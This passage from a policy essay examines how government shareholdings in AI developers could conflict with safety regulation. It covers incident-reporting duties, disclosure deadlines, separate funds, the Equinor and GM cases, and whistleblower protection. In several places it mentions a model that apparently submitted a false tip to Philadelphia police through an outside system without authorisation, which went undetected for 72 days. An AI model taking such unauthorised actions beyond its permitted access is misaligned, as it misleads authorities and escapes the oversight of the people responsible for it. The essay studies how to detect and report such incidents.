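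The other provision is more troubling because it could let a federal stake weaken California's reporting requirement without a vote in Congress. *Senate Bill No. 53* does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, and a share agreement would be such a contract. If the agreement required the company to report certain incidents to the federal shareholder and tell nobody else, the company could argue that it no longer had to report them to California. Courts would have to decide to what extent that argument was valid.

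### When the government hears first

Sometimes it is right to tell the government before the public. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that unreleased models at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

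The models had found faults in other people's systems, which is not a safety failure in the usual sense. But the discovery was dangerous, and the companies could have kept it to themselves. It also didn't fit California's definition of an incident, because nobody had suffered harm.

The security argument for their approach is strong. Anyone who learns how to break a widely used code can attack every system that still relies on it, and replacing the code may take years. So security researchers commonly warn those who can fix a flaw before publishing the details. On 2 December the National Security Agency had urged the owners of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer standards, which the companies say are unaffected. Publishing the method that day would have helped attackers more than those owners.

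As a result, outsiders had to trust the claim of "no immediate threat" because they couldn't check it. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and also saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), but its information came from an American briefing. Bitcoin's price fell sharply even though the findings reportedly did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

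Both companies warned the government without a federal stake, so a stake wasn't necessary for that. A stake might have made outsiders less willing to believe the reassurance, because the government would have had money in the companies whose news it was helping to manage. It would also have given the government inside information about its own investments, which it could not properly have traded on.

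Intelligence agencies sometimes want to exploit a software flaw instead of fixing it. A government that learns of a flaw before the public does may therefore have its own reasons to delay disclosure, whether or not it owns shares in the company.

The argument for secrecy is also much weaker in a case like Philadelphia's, where the model had stopped, the tip gave criminals nothing to copy, and the police needed to know that it was false. Keeping the whole incident between a company and its federal shareholder would not have made anyone safer, though it is reasonable to hide the address of a vulnerable website.

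### Putting reports in the share agreement

A government that wants better information can ask for it when it takes the shares, as Australia did with Austal. An AI developer could promise to report any unauthorised action by a model on an outside system within 72 hours, whether or not the action caused harm. That promise would have covered the Philadelphia tip, which no statute covered.

The agreement could also require the company to search its test logs every week and let federal specialists inspect them. This might be the most useful term, because it addresses the 72 days that passed before Anthropic knew what had happened. Weekly searches wouldn't catch everything, because someone has to think to look for a model that fills in police forms, and the failures that matter most may be ones nobody expected.

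In the illustrative case, inspections that raised the chance of discovery from 0.4 to 0.7 would raise the expected cost of hiding from 60 to 105. A contractual penalty of 50 for concealment would raise it to 80 without inspections. With either measure, the company would still report despite some political cost, and with the inspections it would do so even at the table's figure of 30.

It is less clear why a developer would agree to this while giving its shares away. The Defense Department can demand its loans back if MP Materials breaks its promises, but a government that had paid nothing would have no loan to recall. It would need some other penalty and would have to be willing to impose it on a company it partly owned. The promises would also bind only developers that had handed over shares, whereas a law could cover all developers.

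The government could get many of the same terms as a customer, without owning shares, because federal agencies buy AI services and could require incident reports in their contracts. A purchase contract or a share agreement may be easier to obtain than a new law, since *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes an administration that would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. A share agreement has the advantage that it could outlast a particular purchase.

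Much would depend on who received the reports. If they went to CAISI's engineers, someone who understood them could ask for the logs and warn other developers about the same fault. If they went only to the office that managed the shares, its staff might treat them as confidential investment information, and the police in Philadelphia might still not be told.

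## Keeping AI regulators independent of the shareholder

A government that owns part of an AI developer loses money whenever its own safety officials hold back one of the company's profitable models. In July 2026, the proposed 5 percent government stake in OpenAI was worth about $43 billion (Young, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to hand Trump's White House a $43bn stake*). A safety order that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost the public fund holding the stake about $4.3 billion.

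The sums have grown since then. In November, investors reportedly agreed to a funding round that valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Anthropic went public on 19 November as a $1.5 trillion company (AP, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*). Its shares opened at $111.50, against an offer price of $83, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The US government has announced no stake in either company, so the losses below are hypothetical.

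| Company and date | Value of the company | Value of 5 percent | Loss to the fund if the company's value falls by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $4.3 billion |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $6.25 billion |
| Anthropic, at its offer price | $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Anthropic, at its first trade | About $2 trillion | About $100 billion | About $10 billion |

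Even the largest of these losses is small for the federal government, which spends roughly $7 trillion a year. Suppose regulators want to hold back an OpenAI model because it has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion and the fund's loss is $6.25 billion, so a government that counted both would hold the model back. But an official whose job is to manage the fund counts only the $6.25 billion. scenarica points out in *The Shareholder's Brake*, a commentary on the OpenAI proposal, that this official could argue against every delay while doing the job honestly.

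Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, worry that regulators may hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the value of a company the government has backed. They give no example of a regulator doing so, and the evidence from American utilities and TEPCO is mixed. The worry is reasonable, but how much a 5 percent stake would add to it depends on the government's existing financial interest.

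### The government's larger claim through tax

The best objection to this argument is that the federal government already takes 21 percent of companies' taxable profits. If investors value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, they think the 79 percent of its future profits left after tax is worth that much. The government's 21 percent is then worth about $332 billion, more than five times as much as the proposed stake.

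A safety order that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the government about $33 billion in future tax and another $6.25 billion through its shares. The stake raises the government's claim on each dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25. If officials can already regulate a company fairly when the government loses 21 cents for each dollar of lost profit, another four cents seems unlikely to corrupt them. These figures assume that OpenAI pays the full tax rate on all its profit, but past losses and deductions will reduce its bill. Even at half the rate, the tax claim would be worth more than twice as much as the stake.

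One reply is that tax gives the government a financial interest in the whole industry, while a stake gives it an interest in one company. If a safety order sends OpenAI's customers to Google and Anthropic, those companies earn the profits and pay the tax, so the government loses little tax revenue, but its OpenAI shares still fall by $6.25 billion. The stake could therefore account for nearly all of the government's financial conflict when an order applies to one company. This seems right, and it matters because regulators will often be deciding about one company's model.

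Critics of state ownership also point out that the public can't look up how much future tax a regulator has given up, but any newspaper can work out what a fall in a listed company's shares has cost them. This already applies to Anthropic. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, according to Deutscher, and until then its official value will change mainly when it raises money. Share prices also move a lot for reasons unrelated to regulation. Anthropic's first trade would have added about $25 billion to a 5 percent stake before any regulator had acted. An honest official would struggle to say how much of a fall was due to a safety order, and a hostile politician might blame the order anyway.

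The remaining reply is that officials take credit for gains on shares as they never do for tax receipts. President Trump has boasted about the returns on the government's Intel shares, and he may not welcome a regulatory order that reverses them. This is plausible but hard to test. Lower Saxony's premier sat on Volkswagen's board and still publicly condemned the company's cheating, at least after the Americans had exposed it.

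The earlier comparison with heavily taxed cigarettes supports the tax objection, but Japan fits it less well. Japanese law requires the finance ministry to own more than a third of Japan Tobacco, and the same ministry oversees the tobacco industry. Japan didn't pass a national ban on smoking in restaurants until 2018, and the ban exempted many small ones. The shares may have contributed to this. But the government also collects a great deal of tobacco tax, and restaurant owners and tobacco growers had allies in the ruling party, so the shares can't be the whole explanation.

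The tax objection therefore refutes the claim that a 5 percent stake would create a financial conflict where none existed. It is weaker when an order targets a single company, or when officials have staked their reputation on one. Anthropic's alternative, which Young describes as special taxes on the AI sector to pay for a "digital dividend", would avoid giving the government a reason to favour one company, but voters who received the dividend might still resent a rule that reduced it.

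### Bank inspectors, oil inspectors and the GM ignition switch

According to scenarica, earlier cases of state ownership mostly worked because the regulator and the shareholder wanted the same thing, such as a solvent bank or a producing oil well. An AI regulator, by contrast, may have to stop a company from selling its best product. The White House came close to this in June, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about twenty vetted partners at the government's request.

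That is a fair description of AI regulation but not of banking or oil. Bank supervisors want banks to survive, but they also forbid dividends and make banks hold more capital than shareholders would like. An inspector who shuts down an oil platform costs its owners money every day it stays closed. Until 2010 a single American agency, the Minerals Management Service, both collected the government's offshore oil royalties and inspected the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers that year, the government suspended deepwater drilling for several months. It then split the agency to separate safety enforcement from royalty collection.

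A carmaker's safety regulator may have to demand an expensive recall, although scenarica also lists carmakers among the companies whose regulators and shareholders agree. The US Treasury owned most of General Motors after rescuing it in 2009 and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later, GM began recalling cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Some GM engineers had known about problems with the switch for about a decade by then. GM's compensation fund linked the defect to 124 deaths.

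The federal car safety agency decided against a formal investigation in 2010, when the Treasury was GM's largest shareholder, but it had made the same decision in 2007, when the government owned no shares. No public evidence shows that the Treasury knew about GM's faulty ignition switch or put pressure on anyone. As with Lower Saxony's stake in Volkswagen, the government's shares don't explain the company's silence, and they gave the government no useful warning.

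The conflict between safety and share value is old, but AI may make it worse. A developer may earn much of its revenue from one or two models, whereas an oil company that loses one platform can keep pumping from the others. Engineers broadly agree on when a corroded pipe is dangerous, but regulators have no comparable standard for when a model is too dangerous to release. When a decision depends heavily on judgment, an official who manages the state's shares has more room to dispute it, and outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the regulator has been lenient.

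### The Commerce Department's several jobs

In the United States, the Commerce Department holds the government's stake in Intel and also tests AI models through CAISI, a centre run by its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre will test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and has renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to reflect directives from the commerce secretary. The chip subsidy programme that paid for the Intel shares also began inside NIST, though President Trump put it under a separate investment office in the department in 2025.

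The department also administers export controls, which the government used in June to restrict two of Anthropic's models. One cabinet member is responsible for a large shareholding, the main federal team that tests frontier models, and one of the few legal tools that can keep a model off the market. The conflict is still mostly potential, because the department has announced no stake in a company whose models it tests. The conflict would become direct if OpenAI's shares went to Commerce.

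Moving the shares to another department would help, but other departments are acquiring shares too. CFR's *The Shareholder State* describes holdings at Defense, Energy and the Development Finance Corporation, under different laws and with no common manager. Two agencies may even own shares in the same company. Commerce arranged to receive stock in USA Rare Earth in June 2026, and the Development Finance Corporation could also become a shareholder through a mine that the company is buying.

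The testing centre seems to be losing what independence it had. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carried an Associated Press investigation which found that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Chris Fall, who had led it, resigned in July after three months, without a public explanation, according to Collins's *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (2026). However, NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance about evaluating models, and has published key practices for handling incidents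 during training and testing.

Reporting to the White House might reduce the commerce secretary's control over the centre, but it would do little to separate the testers from the shareholder, because the president himself has promoted the stakes. The Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force that told AI companies to report rogue behaviour, has a similar problem. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Bessent has also argued for putting developers' shares into children's investment accounts. If the government did this, he would help both to receive incident reports and to run a scheme that lost value when those reports became public.

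### Britain's fund and its mislaid disclosures

Britain has a similar arrangement on a much smaller scale. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation, began inside the science department, and so did the unit that became the government's Sovereign AI fund. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade is now responsible for the fund. The institute presumably moved there too, and if so, one minister oversees both.

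For now this matters less than it would in Washington. The fund has £640 million for British start-ups, while the institute works mostly on models from large American companies. The institute also can't order anyone to withdraw a model. A conflict would arise if one of the fund's companies began training models powerful enough for the institute to test, and the institute's findings threatened that company's next funding round.

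A more ordinary conflict has already come to light. The fund's managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, stands to profit personally from three start-ups it has backed, according to *Tony Blair's daughter-in-law, who runs Britain’s Sovereign AI fund, stands to profit* (Williamson, 2026). Her conflict-of-interest statement of 10 November 2026 lists carried interest, a manager's share of an investment fund's profits, in 17 vehicles that her former employers set up. Three of these relate to CuspAI and Olix, which the government's fund has backed. She also invested her own money in another of the fund's start-ups.

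Ashman had declared these interests, so the department knew about them. Williamson found out because officials refused a freedom of information request on grounds of cost and accidentally attached the documents to the refusal. The disclosures do not concern safety failures, but they show that a conflict-of-interest rule can work inside a government without informing the public. They also show that moving shares into a specialist fund brings in specialists, who usually come from the industry and may still have money in it.

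### Taking away the votes

The simplest safeguard is to give the government shares that carry no votes. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends capping or suspending the state's voting rights, and either keeping the state off the board or giving any seats to independent directors with a narrow financial mandate. These limits would make it harder for a minister to use the shares to choose a chief executive or influence what a chatbot may say about the government.

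Making the government's shares non-voting wouldn't change what they are worth, so the regulator's conflict would be as large as before. It also wouldn't stop informal pressure, as Intel's dealings with its passive shareholder suggest. A shareholder without votes or directors would be poorly placed to ask about safety failures, and directors with a purely financial mandate would have a reason to ask only about expensive ones. Non-voting shares would protect the company from the government quite well, but would do very little for the public if the company were hiding a safety failure.

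### A separate fund, and the lesson of Equinor

A separate fund addresses the problem more directly. Kalash would bar any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI systems from holding the shares, and CFR also wants to separate investment management from regulatory decisions. The OECD's guidelines on state-owned companies, revised in 2024, recommend the same separation. They also advise governments to manage their shares through one body, or at least to centrally coordinate the bodies that hold them, and to leave daily business to the companies' managers.

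The OECD wrote these non-binding guidelines mainly for companies that a state controls. They generally do not cover stakes under 10 percent that independent asset managers hold without seeking control. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI might therefore fall outside them, especially if an independent fund held it. A government could still choose to follow them.

Norway has tried separating the safety regulator from the state's shareholding for longer than most countries, in an industry where safety failures can kill people. The state owns 67 percent of Equinor, the country's largest oil company. In 2004 the government moved safety regulation from the Petroleum Directorate, which promotes efficient use of oil and gas, to a new Petroleum Safety Authority. For years afterwards the petroleum ministry held the Equinor shares while the safety authority reported to the labour ministry. Ministers and civil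 servants don't sit on Equinor's board, and the state tries to act like an ordinary shareholder, exercising its influence through the general meeting.

The safety authority can order a company to stop work, and it publishes its investigation reports, including those about Equinor. Anyone who suspects the authority of protecting the state's investment can at least read what it found. This is an advantage over a system in which a minister decides whether to release the regulator's findings.

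But separation didn't make the authority tough. In 2019 Norway's Auditor General reported that the authority's inspections had sometimes had little effect on how companies managed safety. The authority often failed to check properly whether companies had corrected the faults it found, and it was slow to use its stronger powers in serious cases. The auditors' examples included Equinor's refinery at Mongstad, the Goliat platform run by the Italian company Eni, and Shell's gas plant at Nyhamna.

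This mixture of companies suggests that the authority wasn't simply sparing Equinor. Norwegian regulation relies heavily on trust between companies, unions and the state, and the auditors' criticism was largely that the authority had trusted companies too much. Equinor was a partner in Goliat, so the state had some financial interest there too, but a general habit of trust explains the findings better than the state's shareholding does. Norway's arrangement kept the shareholder at a distance from the inspectors, but it could not ensure that inspectors insisted on seeing repairs for themselves. In Japan, too, the new nuclear regulator was probably tough as much because of the 2011 disaster as because it was separate from the industry ministry.

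Norway's Auditor General answers to parliament, not to the ministries, so someone outside the government could say publicly that a safety regulator was too weak. An American AI fund would need a similar auditor with access to both the fund and the testers. Without one, the fund and the testers could both answer to the same president, and nobody would be responsible for comparing what they told him.

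A shareholding fund that knows nothing about safety can't pressure the regulator over a particular incident, but the regulator also loses a possible source of warnings. UK Financial Investments, which held the British government's bank shares at arm's length, seems to have given no warning of misconduct.

Datta instead suggests limiting how long the conflict lasts by having the government decide, before it buys shares, when it will sell them. Its shares could be the first sold when a company goes public, so that no official would have to choose the moment. OpenAI's planned listing would make this easy to arrange. But this approach doesn't suit a fund that is supposed to pay the public a dividend for decades.

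### A stake in every developer

OpenAI's proposal for a stake in every leading developer would give the government less reason to protect any one of them. Suppose a safety order cut OpenAI's value by $125 billion and half of that value went to Anthropic. The fund would lose $6.25 billion on its OpenAI shares and gain about $3.1 billion on its Anthropic shares.

If an industry-wide rule lowered the value of both companies by a tenth, however, the fund would lose $13.75 billion, more than twice what it would lose with shares in OpenAI alone. Equal stakes would therefore make it easier to discipline one company and harder to impose a demanding rule on all of them, such as a broad duty to report incidents. Such stakes work much like the corporate tax, except that everyone can see the losses. scenarica adds that a government with shares in the established developers would have a reason to protect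 them from newcomers, including any with a safer design.

Equal stakes may also be impossible to get. In early July, Anthropic and the White House hadn't discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and its directors would have to explain to those investors why they were giving away $75 billion. If only OpenAI gave the government shares, the fund would be tied to one company, which equal stakes were meant to avoid.

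### A public list of holdings

CFR tracks the government's deals itself but argues that outside researchers shouldn't have to. It proposes a public register that would list each stake's cost, current value, attached rights and legal authority, and how the government plans to sell it. The OECD similarly recommends in its guidelines that governments publish a yearly report on all their companies.

A register would let journalists see when the department assessing a model also owned part of its developer. It would be even more useful if it included the share agreements, because outsiders can't object to a clause that weakens California's reporting duty if they haven't seen it.

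The register should also cover officials' own investments. CFR notes questions about whether the interests of the president's family and associates have affected which companies get support, and Britain's disclosures show how little the public may otherwise learn about such interests. But the register wouldn't record phone calls or safety failures. It might even add to the pressure on regulators, because everyone could compare the published value of the government's shares from year to year.

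### Investigators who work for neither side

The remaining safeguards are meant to make the facts public whatever the shareholder wants. The best-known model comes from aviation. In the 1970s, Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Department of Transportation, because the board's investigators might have to criticise the department's own regulators. The board establishes why a crash happened and publishes its findings, but it can't fine anyone or ground an airline.

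An equivalent for AI could examine a company's logs after an incident and say whether the developer or the government's testers had missed a warning. Because it would approve no models and own no shares, it would have no decision or investment of its own to defend. Anthropic has let the research group METR investigate some of its incidents, but this was voluntary, and a company can refuse. The investigators of the A400M crash had legal powers but belonged to Spain's defence ministry, and their full report remained confidential.

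Investigators need evidence that the company can't quietly delete. Kalash suggests that developers with public support place safety documentation in escrow, where an independent party keeps a copy. His proposal is meant for companies that fail, but the copy would also help investigators at a successful company.

This safeguard works only if investigators outside the company learn that an incident happened. A board that is independent by law can also become less independent in practice. In 2025 President Trump dismissed the transportation board's vice-chairman. A board whose members feared dismissal would be least reliable when investigating a company the president had publicly praised.

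Courts could apply some of the same pressure. Kalash wants a firm rule that public ownership brings no exemption from product liability, competition law or model safety rules. People harmed by a model could then sue the developer even if its regulator was reluctant to act, and could demand internal documents. In the earlier model, damages would add to the cost of a failed cover-up, and no official could reduce them. But lawsuits are slow, and a near miss usually leaves no victim who could sue.

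### Protecting the people who know

Whistleblowers can reveal failures that no inspector or shareholder would think to ask about. The hypothetical developer discussed earlier hid its incident because a federal shareholder had added a political cost of $30 million. If employees trust that they can speak safely, and this raises the chance of discovery from 40 to 50 percent, hiding the incident costs an expected $90 million, against $80 million for reporting it, so the company reports it. Any chance of discovery above about 44 percent would be enough.

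Whether employees trust a reporting channel depends on who receives their warnings. In 2000 Japan's nuclear safety agency gave TEPCO documents identifying the man who had reported the company. An American engineer might likewise hesitate to report a safety failure to a testing centre if the department that ran it owned shares in her employer. If her job was managing catastrophic risks, California law would let her go to the state attorney general instead.

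Anthropic's stock market listing adds another route to disclosure. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties in large cases, and federal law forbids listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected securities violations. But these rules cover misleading investors, so an engineer who knew about a dangerous but financially trivial fault might not qualify for either the money or the protection. Whistleblowers also can't report a fault that appears only in logs nobody has read.

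### Deadlines for companies and governments

Without a fixed deadline for reporting safety failures, managers can wait for a convenient moment, perhaps after an election or a share sale. A deadline removes that choice and probably makes early reporting less politically risky, because managers can tell a minister who complains that the law required it. It also makes a regulator's leniency easier to spot, since anyone who knows the deadline and the date of the report can see whether the company was late.

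A company that wants more time can get around the reporting deadlines in California and New York, however short they are, by not looking for incidents or by deciding that what it found doesn't meet the narrow definition. A law could close both gaps by requiring the regular log searches and wider reporting suggested earlier for a share agreement.

Governments also need a deadline for publishing the reports they receive. Without one, a developer could report an incident within 72 hours and the public might not learn of it for a year. The law could require the receiving agency to release a summary within, say, 90 days, unless an official outside the department that owned the shares certified that publication would create a security risk. The agency could withhold the details of an unrepaired flaw but not the fact that an incident had occurred. Officials could still abuse the exception, but each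 delay would require a signature from someone whose department had no stake in the company.
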